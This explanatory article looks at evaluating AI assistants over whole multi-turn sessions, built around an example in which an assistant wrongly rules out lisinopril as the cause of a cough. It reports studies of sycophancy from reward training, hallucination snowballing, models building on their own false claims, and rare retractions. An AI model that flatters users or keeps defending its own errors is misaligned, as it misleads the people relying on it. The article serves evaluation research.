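# Evaluating AI assistants by where a user's inquiry ends up

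## What it means to judge a whole inquiry

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look into questions such as what is causing a symptom, whether a story about a historical figure is true, or which of two pensions pays more. An inquiry like that usually takes several messages, and between messages the person may search, read and change their mind. Most tests of assistants grade one answer at a time, but a smaller body of work grades the whole inquiry by what the person believes and decides once they stop. The two grades can differ, for example when the assistant makes a confident mistake near the start and everything the person asks afterwards rests on it.

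### A session about a cough

Suppose a man started lisinopril, a common blood pressure tablet, two months ago and has had a dry cough for three weeks. He tells an assistant both facts and asks what is causing the cough. The assistant replies that he has an allergy, and that the tablet can't be responsible because a cough from it would have started in the first few days. The claim about the tablet is false. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and according to *Antihypertensives associated adverse events* (Altoum, Al-Mahayri and Ali, 2023), these drugs give 5–35% of patients a dry cough, which can start anywhere from days to several months into treatment.

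The man believes the reply. He asks which allergy tablets won't make him sleepy, then how long to try them before giving up, then how to get rid of dust mites in a bedroom, then what people usually take for an allergic cough when the tablets fail. These are sensible questions. Suppose the assistant answers all four correctly. At the end, the man still has the same cough and is still taking lisinopril.

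The example has to assume that the tablet caused the cough. Shaughnessy's *Two-thirds of coughs developing in patients using an ACE-inhibitor* summarises a meta-analysis that attributes most coughs in people taking ACE inhibitors to something else. So a good first answer would have named lisinopril only as a possible cause worth raising with a doctor. That would still have changed the session, because *Chronic Cough in Adults* lists stopping the ACE inhibitor among the first steps in managing a chronic cough.

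Doctors make the same mistake without software. In *Chronic cough and a normal chest X-ray*, specialists diagnosed ACE-inhibitor cough in 14% of the patients referred by general practitioners, who had presumably underrated this side effect. Pharmacy records in *Dose-dependent relationships in potential prescribing cascades* suggest that more medicines tend to follow. Patients start an ACE inhibitor first and collect cold preparations, antihistamines, antibiotics or inhalers later more often than the reverse, and the pattern is stronger at higher doses.

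How should a grader score the man's session? Checked one by one against the questions he asked, four of the five replies are right. A stricter grader might fail all four of those, on the ground that a good reply would have challenged the assumption behind the question. Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *MedRedFlag*, graded in this stricter way. They collected questions from a medical forum on Reddit where clinicians had corrected a false assumption and had not simply answered as asked, and put 100 of them to several models. GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of cases but went on to supply what the question wanted in 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the figures were 78% and 60%. Even when the researchers handed the models a list of the false assumptions, GPT-5 still went along with them in 60% of cases and Claude in 33%. In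 that test the patient brought the error along, whereas in the cough session the assistant supplied it, but by turn two the questions look much the same. (Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.)

### Terms

A *turn* is one user message and the assistant's reply to it. A *session* is all the turns a user spends on one question, plus the searching and reading between them. The *trajectory* is the sequence of questions, answers, sources the user reads and beliefs the user holds during the session. An *early error* is a false claim the assistant makes in the first turns, and *error persistence* is the probability that the user or the assistant still believes or relies on that claim at a later turn.

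*Per-turn accuracy* is the share of replies that are correct when each is judged on its own. For the cough session it is 80%. The *session outcome* is what the user believes, how confidently, and what the user decides when the session ends. The man's outcome is bad on all three counts. Researchers can measure part of the session outcome with a simple questionnaire like the one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), in which people report after a conversation how much they now agree with a statement and how confident they are. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes comparing the state an interaction leaves someone in with the state a relevant alternative trajectory would have left them in, at a stated time afterwards. For the cough session, the natural alternative is one in which the same man asks the same opening question and gets a correct first reply.

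Two facts about the machinery matter throughout. A model ordinarily receives the whole earlier conversation as text with each new request, its own replies included, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, so the false claim about lisinopril is part of the input at turns two to five. And developers train models by reward: the model writes responses, a set of signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely, in the account that OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives. (Anthropic also lets developers write the assistant's earlier messages themselves. That is handy for an experimenter who wants to plant an error at turn one and watch what happens.)

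*Sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, can result from the rewards used in training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses, and began withdrawing it three days later. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI conceded in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Thumbs ratings are especially short-term, since the user rates a single reply, usually before finding out whether it was any good.

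A *user simulator* is a language model that plays the user in a test or in training. *TRACER* (2026) formally defines the simulator as a policy that takes a user profile and the dialogue so far and generates the next user message. The assistant responds under its own policy, and the session ends when the user reaches the goal, drops out or hits a limit on turns. Running the two together many times produces a distribution of trajectories, which researchers can compare with the distribution from real people.

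### Five turns in numbers

It is tempting to conclude from the cough that early errors are the worst kind. Some arithmetic shows why that doesn't follow.

Suppose a session has five turns and the assistant makes one error. Each later turn has a 20% chance of exposing the error, perhaps because the assistant corrects itself or the user reads something that contradicts it, and an exposed error is gone for the rest of the session. Four later turns could expose an error made at turn 1, so it survives to the end with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$. If we count a later turn as affected when the error remains after it, this error affects an average of $0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 = 2.36$ later turns. An error at turn 5 affects no later turns, but it always survives to the end because no later turn can expose it.

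| Turn of the error | Chance it survives to the end | Later turns affected, on average | Per-turn accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 2.36 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 1.95 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 80% |

Per-turn accuracy does not measure any of this. Which row is worst depends on what one counts as harm. If only the final belief matters, the last row is worst, because that error always remains at the end, but if the concern is wasted effort, bad searches and bad purchases along the way, the top row is worst.

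Suppose a false belief at the end does harm $L$ and each affected turn does harm $d$. The error at turn 1 then does $0.41L + 2.36d$ of harm on average, and the error at turn 5 does $L$, so the early error is worse when $d$ is more than a quarter of $L$. In general, if each turn exposes the error with probability $c$, the early error is worse when $d/L$ is more than $c/(1-c)$, however long the session is. This threshold is 1/19 when the chance of exposure is 5% and 1 when it is 50%.

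So a lot depends on $c$, and there is no reason to think it stays fixed. A man reading about dust mites is unlikely to come across a page about lisinopril, which lowers $c$. But his antihistamines won't work, and that evidence may raise $c$ around turn five. The model also assumes that exposing an error removes it from the user's thinking, which is optimistic. An early error has more turns to spread through and more chances to be corrected, so whether it does more harm on balance is an empirical question.

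### Why tests grade single answers, and the early alternatives

Grading single answers became standard for decent reasons. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) points out that in a classic benchmark the test item contains most of the relevant evidence, the response is the natural thing to assess, and nothing the model does on one item changes the conditions of a later one. The last condition fails in the cough session, where the first reply effectively determined the next four questions. The paper recommends adding interactive tests where interaction is part of the ability being tested, and warns against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation.

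A tester also cannot always judge a session by picking out its most informative message and grading the reply to that. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) examined how users spread their requests over a conversation. In 30% of the conversations in a commercial dataset, and 49% of those in a research collection called PRISM, no single user message contained more than half of the session's distinct content words.

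Many multi-turn tests still give each conversation a single grade. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Interaction* (Ding and Tan, 2026) criticizes current methods for often reducing a conversation to overall correctness or preference. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), which ran 18 models against simulated clients, shows how much a single grade can hide. Among conversations that passed on the quality of the advice, the share that failed the client's critical needs ranged from 38% for GPT-6 Astra to 90% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with a median of 74%. This is a related but different problem from the one here, because it concerns whether clients' needs were met rather than whether their beliefs were true.

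The idea of grading the interaction predates these papers. Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, introduced HALIE, a framework that recorded each session as a trace, the full sequence of what the screen showed and what the user did. They gathered 1,015 traces over five tasks, from trivia questions to metaphor writing, with four models of the time: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 from AI21 Labs. Models that answered better alone mostly also helped people more, but there were exceptions. On nutrition questions, the smallest GPT-3 version, TextBabbage, was the worst of the four by itself, yet its users did as well as those with the strongest model. On crosswords, users rated the strongest model, TextDavinci, the most helpful, although it significantly improved their letter accuracy on only one puzzle of five and was associated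 with worse solutions on another. Lee and colleagues suspected that fluent, confident misinformation was the cause.

*IQA-EVAL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced human users with a simulator that questioned the assistant, settled on an answer and then graded the conversation. This was cheap, and the simulator's ratings correlated reasonably well with human ones (around 0.6 with GPT-4 as the simulator). The study also gave some early evidence for single-answer scores. Across five assistants, accuracy without interaction and accuracy after interaction correlated at 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.87 on another. But five assistants is a small sample, and the sessions rarely went past two turns, so an early error had little chance to affect later ones. The simulated users were also suspiciously good. With TextBabbage as the assistant, GPT-4 in the user's role reached the right answer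 83% of the time, against 52% for the humans in the HALIE study, presumably because GPT-4 already knew many of the answers.

In HALIE's question-answering and crossword tasks, and in IQA-EVAL, the assistant received only the latest message, which limits what both projects can show about early errors. The assistant could not build directly on its own earlier mistake, so a mistake could spread only through the user.

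### Three routes

In current assistants, an early error can affect later turns in more than one way. The assistant receives its own false reply as part of the conversation and may treat it as settled. The error can also misdirect later searches. The man with the cough looks up allergies and never types "lisinopril", and an assistant that searches on his behalf may do the same, so the pages that would have corrected the error never come up.

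The remaining route is the user, who may believe what the assistant said. Even good answers don't guarantee good decisions. In one randomised medical trial, the people who received good answers did not go on to make good decisions. People can also accept bad answers, even when they start out confident. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered survey questions with an average confidence of 95%, then met an assistant that argued for a wrong answer. The assistant persuaded them 42% of the time when they could talk with it, and 17% of the time when it gave only a fixed hint.

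## How an assistant carries its own early error forward

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In the cough session, if $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the man's first two messages and $a_1$ is the first reply, the model draws its second reply $a_2$ from

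$$P(a_2 \mid q_1, a_1, q_2).$$

The false sentence about lisinopril in $a_1$ shifts the probabilities just as the man's words do, and nothing in the input marks it as a guess.

Training pushes a model to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. People who have just written that a tablet can't be causing a cough seldom blame the tablet in the next paragraph, so a model trained on their writing gives that reversal a low probability. Models do sometimes correct themselves, but how often they do has to be measured.

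### Snowballing

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of a model carrying its own error forward within a single reply. Asked whether 9677 is a prime number, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When the researchers asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 divides 9677, it correctly said no.

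The team wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first asked whether a number is prime, the second whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a chain of flights connects two cities. They expected wrong answers because models of the time usually answered before explaining. The first token was Yes or No in 96% of GPT-4's replies and 98% of ChatGPT's (then running on GPT-3.5). A model can't reliably test a large number for primality, or trace a route through a dozen flights, in the computation behind one token. So the Yes or No was partly a guess, and the explanation that followed had to support it.

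ChatGPT answered 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 only 17%. The researchers then took the false claims from the explanations and put each one back to the same model in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of these claims therefore didn't come from a lack of knowledge. The models made them to fit an answer they had already given, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues named *hallucination snowballing*. (A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.)

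Every number in the first set was prime and every correct answer in the other two was No, so a model that tended to give the same answer could have very high or very low accuracy on a set without any reasoning. The follow-up check has a milder version of this problem, because the correct answer to a check question was normally No.

Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed the errors on the senator questions and cut them to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. But when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, its reasoning contained snowballed claims about 95% of the time, because a mistake in an early step shaped the later ones. Many current models reason before they answer, so the problem of committing to an instant Yes or No matters less now. But the mechanism remains, and it should work between turns as well as within a reply, since the model processes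 the next turn as a continuation of the same text.

### Lost in conversation

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models perform when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They took single-message tasks from existing tests and split each into *shards*, small pieces that together contain the same information. In one maths problem, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The sharded version opens by asking only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages supply the rate, the target and the melting, at most one fact per turn. An assistant that answers once it has the rate and the target will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour, leaving Jay with a net gain of 12.

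GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and phrasing it to suit the conversation. After each reply, another component decided whether the assistant had attempted a full answer and, if so, scored it. On tasks with a single right answer, the conversation ended at the first correct attempt or when the shards ran out. This rule is fairly generous, since an assistant could be wrong several times and still get full marks.

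The experiment covered 600 instructions over six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, describing a table in a sentence, and summarising around twenty documents with citations. The 15 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, to GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all available by spring 2025. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original message, a single message listing all the shards, and a conversation. In total, there were more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

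Scores in conversation averaged 39% lower, in relative terms, than scores on the original message, and every model got worse on every task. Models given the shards in a single message kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Better models lost nearly as much as weaker ones. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62.5% of its single-message score and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%. The two reasoning models in the sample, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out lengthy working before they answer, kept 64% and 61%.

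Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts. For the scores $S$ from ten runs on the same instruction, they defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

Two models can differ in aptitude and reliability yet both average 60%. One might solve the same six tasks out of ten every time, while the other can solve nine of the ten, but each in only about two runs out of three. In the experiment, moving to conversation reduced aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving the best and worst runs on the same instruction about 50 points apart. The models mostly still had the ability to solve the tasks, but whether they used it depended on how a particular conversation went.

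Making the models less random didn't fix this. At the lowest *temperature*, the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens, GPT-4o's unreliability on single messages fell from 17.8 points to 2.8. In conversation it stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user was also set to the lowest temperature. Laban and Hayashi argue that this happens because one different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

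If early attempts do lasting damage, conversations in which the assistant tries to answer sooner should end worse. Only the coding and maths tasks had enough variation in the timing of the first attempt to check this, because on the other four the models usually attempted an answer straight away. The table gives average scores by how far through the conversation the first attempt came.

| Model | First 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | Last 20% |
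|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.0 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.2 | 35.6 | 55.3 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Average of all 15 | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

The average score more than doubles from left to right, although a few models dip at the end, most clearly DeepSeek-R1 among those shown. This is a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. An assistant that waits has more information when it first answers, and some problems may be both harder and more likely to prompt an early answer. However, an assistant that answers early gets more attempts, which should have helped its score.

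A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to isolating the cause. At the end of a sharded conversation, the simulated user restated every shard in one final message. That message held the same information as the single-message list, so the main difference was the conversation before it. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 76.6% this way and 90.9% with the list alone, while GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5% and 84.4%. The earlier conversation lowered their scores by about 14 and 18 points, even though the final message contained the complete task.

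The final answers also showed signs of the earlier attempts. On most of the tasks examined, each new attempt was longer than the last, and final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to single-message prompts. Even fully correct Python programs were 27% longer when they came from a conversation. Laban and Hayashi think the models kept patching old answers without dropping assumptions that the user's later messages had ruled out.

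Translation was the exception. When each turn supplied two more sentences of a German document, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated about as well as when they received the whole document at once. A bad translation of the second sentence does little harm to the translation of the ninth. An early error does damage when a later answer depends on it, as the man's choice of tablet depends on whether he has an allergy.

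### Misread intent or lost ability?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that performance drops but reject the explanation. They argue that guessing early is a reasonable policy for a model whose training rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. The trouble starts when the user adds a detail without saying whether the guess was right. The model takes this as approval and builds on the guess, when the user meant the new detail as a correction. They write the probability of a reply $R$ after a conversation $C$ as a sum over the things $I$ that the user might want:

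$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C).$$

The factor $P(R \mid I)$ represents the model's skill at a clearly stated task, and $P(I \mid C)$ represents its understanding of what the task is. On this account, only the model's understanding of the task gets worse in conversation.

They repeated the test on four of the six tasks with some newer models, putting the shards in a logical order to avoid needless confusion. The problem remained after about another half-year of progress. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, fell from over 90% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with its thinking mode on fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

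Liu and colleagues then placed a second model, called a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator read the conversation and rewrote it as one complete request, following a few rules drawn from earlier failures. One rule was to assume that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. With the mediator, GPT-5.2 recovered to 72.6% and DeepSeek to 81.9%. Forgetting is probably not the main difficulty, because a memory system that looked up facts from the conversation only raised GPT-4o-mini from 53.6% to 56.5%, whereas the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

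The result supports their view that the models keep most of their skill, which fits the small loss of aptitude that Laban and Hayashi found. It is weaker evidence about why scores drop. The assistant receives only the mediator's rewritten request, without its own earlier attempts, so scores should recover whether the problem was misread intent or those attempts. The paper also claims that bigger models can't close the gap, because the information about what the user wants is missing from the conversation. That seems too strong for these tests, since the user has supplied every detail by the final turn.

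Both studies deal with underspecified tasks, in which the assistant guesses what the user wants because the user hasn't said it yet. The man with the cough, however, gave both relevant facts in his first message, and the assistant got the pharmacology wrong. A false claim about the world might carry over into later answers more easily than a wrong guess about intent, because the user is unlikely to contradict it. It might also carry over less easily, if the model has learned the correct facts and produces them when the next question touches on them.

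### When the error is about a fact

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested factual claims over three turns, starting from 950 questions: 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each reply, another model wrote a natural follow-up question. Outside programming, the assistant had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge looked up each source, read the full text where it could, and counted the claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist as cited or didn't support the claim. A programming reply failed as a whole if it used a package or function that doesn't exist, or invented an option for a real one.

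To keep costs down, the team scored 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based areas and all 200 in programming. These are the rates for the strongest model in each of the two families that the team tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
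| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped a lot on research and medical questions, but it left GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Claude slightly worse on coding. It was much better at fixing references than what the models wrote about them. On research questions, Claude's share of bad references dropped from 39% to 7%, while its share of claims that went beyond their source dropped from 84% to 30%.

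These rates include some true statements, such as those that cite the wrong year or add a small detail the source doesn't contain, so they don't measure how often statements are false. The models date from late 2025, and today's presumably do better. Average rates without thinking or search fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later.

On legal, research and medical questions, hallucinations became more common with each turn. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes. They found that 20% of the incorrect references GPT-5.2 gave at turn one on research questions reappeared in later turns, compared with 12.5% for GPT-5.2 with thinking and 4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

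This is roughly the closest the study comes to measuring error persistence, and the figure is mostly low. Even the worst model repeated only one in five of its bad references. True persistence must be higher, because a false claim can reappear without its reference, and a later answer can depend on a claim without repeating it. Still, old errors are unlikely to explain the whole upward trend, because the type of question clearly matters too, apart from anything the assistant said before. The follow-up questions were meant to be specific and build on the discussion, and specific questions are harder to answer with an accurate citation. In programming conversations, by contrast, hallucinations became less common as users moved from broad requests to fixing one function.

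*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by keeping the last question the same. It contains 801 questions in finance, law and medicine, each with a lead-in of one to four related questions. The assistant answers the lead-in questions itself, then the final question, and the researchers compare that last answer with the one it gives without the lead-in. An answer's main score combines the share of its statements that a reference answer supports with the share of required facts that it covers. A separate score counts contradictions.

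Most models covered fewer facts, or supported fewer of their statements, after a conversation, and contradicted the reference more. The updated version of the paper includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, which was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro both with and without the lead-in questions. But the size of the loss is nothing like 39% in the cases the paper spells out. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B went from 19.9 to 17.7 out of 100 on the main score, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B from 22.9 to 22.1. (Both are weak, and a model that knows little about law to begin with has less to lose.)

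Chen and colleagues then asked whether the conversation's length or the model's earlier errors caused the loss. Longer conversations made answers wordier, with more tokens per correct fact, but only slightly affected accuracy. The content of the earlier answers mattered more. For 100 finance questions, the team replaced Qwen2.5-7B's earlier answers with correct ones that people had written from evidence. Its final answers improved and were better than those it gave with no conversation, so a conversation can help a model if its earlier answers are right.

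They also ran the opposite test on 85 questions that GPT-4o could answer well with no earlier turns, changing only the turn before the final question. Adding correct but unrelated material made the answers somewhat worse, unrelated false statements made them worse still, and false statements on the same subject had the largest effect by a wide margin. This is good evidence that a relevant error in an earlier turn can spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right. But the researchers planted those errors, so the test can't show how often they occur naturally. In histories that the models wrote themselves, the accuracy of the intermediate answers correlated only moderately with the accuracy of the final one ($r = 0.36$).

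Letting the model retrieve information at every turn removed the loss. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0 after a conversation with retrieval at each turn, compared with 40.8 when it answered the question with retrieval but no prior conversation. Its score fell to 37.8 when the system used the whole previous conversation as the search query, which suggests that earlier errors can also make the search results worse.

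### Why models seldom take a claim back

An early error would do less harm if assistants noticed it and told the user. An assistant's explicit withdrawal of a claim it made earlier is a *retraction*. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied retractions that come immediately and without prompting. (Models also drop correct claims when users push back, which is a separate failure.)

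Researchers collected wrong answers from three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Olmo 2 7B, that the models could have recognised as wrong. Asked for a politician born in New York City, for example, a model might name Hillary Clinton, even though it correctly gives a different birthplace when asked directly where she was born. Each model then continued writing after its own wrong answer. On questions like the one about the politician, the models retracted 26%, 11% and 13% of their wrong answers, respectively. On questions that asked for a child of a named person, they retracted 15%, 3% and 1.5%. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they retracted were in fact wrong.

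Yang and Jia tested whether the models detected their mistakes without acknowledging them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell right answers from wrong ones on unrelated trivia and science questions. The probe was poor at identifying the models' own wrong answers but much better at predicting which answers they would retract. While a model was writing a wrong answer, its internal state usually resembled the state that goes with a right one. Yang and Jia call this state the model's momentary belief, and it can contradict the answer the same model gives when asked separately.

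The researchers also changed the internal state directly. When they pushed it towards "wrong", the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers, including some correct ones. When they pushed it towards "right", the models retracted almost none. Part of the effect came from the models writing more. On the politician-style questions, Llama stopped straight after its answer 74% of the time, so it had no chance to check the answer. After the push towards "wrong", it almost never stopped there.

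Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. The *self-correction blind spot* is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's own}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

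A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is its own instead of the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own therefore has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. The tests ranged from trivial questions to real mistakes in multi-step mathematics, and the gap appeared even on the trivial questions. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3 but did not correct the same statement in its own output. Two closed models had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

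This blind spot probably comes from the example conversations used to train models. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. The typical example had none in the standard collections, but in two large collections generated by reasoning models, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Adding the word "Wait" after a planted error shrank the blind spot by 89%, so the models were already able to correct the error.

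The 64.5% figure comes from planted errors, many of which the model would never have made, so it's easy to read too much into it. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It's unclear whether they missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it. If the model in the cough session doesn't know that an ACE-inhibitor cough can take months to appear, it won't catch the mistake no matter who seems to have made it.

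The two conditions differ in where the error appears as well as in who made it. The user's error comes before the model starts its reply, while the model's own error comes in the middle of one. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences. An error from an earlier turn falls between the two conditions, because the model made the error but is now starting a fresh reply, so the blind spot could be smaller there.

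Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on these tests. After a planted error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with thinking off and 89% of the time with thinking on. Yang and Jia left reasoning models out of their study because these models retract so often. Since many current assistants reason before answering, one could conclude that the problem is mostly solved.

The conversation results count against that. When Laban and Hayashi spread a task over several turns, the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as that of other models, and a newer DeepSeek model did no better in the test by Liu and colleagues. Perhaps reasoning helps a model catch mistakes in the answer it is drafting, but helps less with reopening an answer from three turns ago after the user has moved on to another question. None of these experiments measured how often a reasoning model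 withdraws a false claim from an earlier turn unprompted. That rate would be more useful for judging a session than any of the figures above.

Tsui suggests that handing a model's output to a second model may help, because the second model receives the mistake as input rather than as its own output. Whether it helps probably depends on when the handover happens. In a study of pipelines where several models work in sequence, errors became harder to detect at each stage, and early checks worked better than a check at the end. Similarly, in the cough session, a second model that reads the first reply sees a claim about lisinopril that it can look up, but if it reads only the fifth, it sees sensible advice about what people take for an allergic cough.

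## How a first answer directs the search that follows

If the man with the cough then searched the web, he would probably look up allergies, not lisinopril. If a page about blood pressure tablets and coughs came up anyway, he would have a reason to skip it, since the assistant has ruled the tablet out. Or he might not search at all, because he thinks he already has the answer.

So a correction can fail at four points. The man may stop searching. If he carries on, the results may not include anything that contradicts the error. If they do, he may not open the page. If he opens it, he may not believe it. Let $s$ be the chance that he carries on searching, $r$ the chance that the results include opposing evidence, $o$ the chance that he opens it and $b$ the chance that he believes it, each given that the earlier steps went well. Leaving aside corrections that the assistant makes by itself, the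 chance that a turn exposes the error is

$$c = s \times r \times o \times b.$$

This is the same $c$ as in the five-turn example. If each step succeeds two times in three, $c$ is about 20%, as it is there. Because the factors multiply, one weak step keeps $c$ low however well the others go. An assistant that does the searching itself has to complete the same four steps.

### Search agents in invented worlds

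In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu measured these steps in *search agents*, models that write their own queries and choose which results to open. The study covers ten models: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Qwen3-Next from Alibaba, GLM-5 from Z.AI and M2.5 from MiniMax.

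The researchers built 1,000 small worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events. Because the content was invented, a model couldn't have memorised facts such as who directed a particular symposium. A program wrote the documents, so the researchers knew which ones supported the right answer. The agent had two tools, a keyword search that returned up to three titles with snippets and a reader that opened one document. It had to answer after a fixed number of tool calls.

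Each comparison runs the same model twice in the same world and changes only the starting condition. Let $Z_w$ be 1 if some outcome happens in world $w$, such as a wrong answer, and 0 if it doesn't. For starting conditions $h_1$ and $h_0$ and $n$ worlds, the *paired contrast* is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w=1}^{n}\left[Z_w(h_1) - Z_w(h_0)\right].$$

If an agent answers wrongly in 70 of 200 worlds under $h_1$ and in 30 under $h_0$, then $\Delta$ is 20 percentage points. The question, the documents and the model are the same in both runs, so the difference comes from the starting condition or from chance.

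### Swapping two documents

In one world, the question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents gave the correct answer, Ines Ashdown, and two gave Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document, and the researchers swapped the order of the two that named a director. The agent had three tool calls, enough to run one search and read two documents.

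For nine models, putting the wrong document first clearly increased the rate of wrong answers. The increase ranged from 7.6 points for GLM-5 to 66 for MiniMax M2.5, with Opus 5 at 26 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 45.5. Fable 5 returned too many empty answers to establish even the direction of the effect. In a second version, the researchers removed the tools and put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt. Which document came first then made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models, while Qwen3-Next showed a difference of 7.5 points.

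Xiao and Yu warn that searching may not be what makes models sensitive to order, because the two versions differ in other ways too. A model that sees all five documents can count three for one answer and two for the other. The first page has only one document for each answer, so an agent with two calls left has little besides their order to help it choose.

Declining to choose is a sensible response to that, and several models often did so. GLM-5 declined in 89% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 67%, compared with 3% for Opus 5. The study counts a refusal as not adopting the wrong answer, which makes GLM-5 look steadier than it was. With the wrong document first, GLM-5 chose an answer in only about 17 of 198 worlds, and at least 15 of those answers were wrong.

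When the wrong document came first, Opus 5's errors came mostly from not opening a document that supported the right answer, while MiniMax M2.5 often opened one and still gave the wrong answer. Opus 5 opened such a document in 58 of 200 runs and never gave the wrong answer in those runs. In the other 142, it gave the wrong answer 43% of the time. MiniMax opened one in 181 runs and gave the wrong answer in 66% of them. The exact numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The effect of document order on Opus 5 was 7 points in one earlier version of the interface and 36 points in another.

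### Ten steps down a dead end

By turn five, the man and his assistant have spent four turns on allergies. That history could keep them investigating allergies even if neither repeats the original claim.

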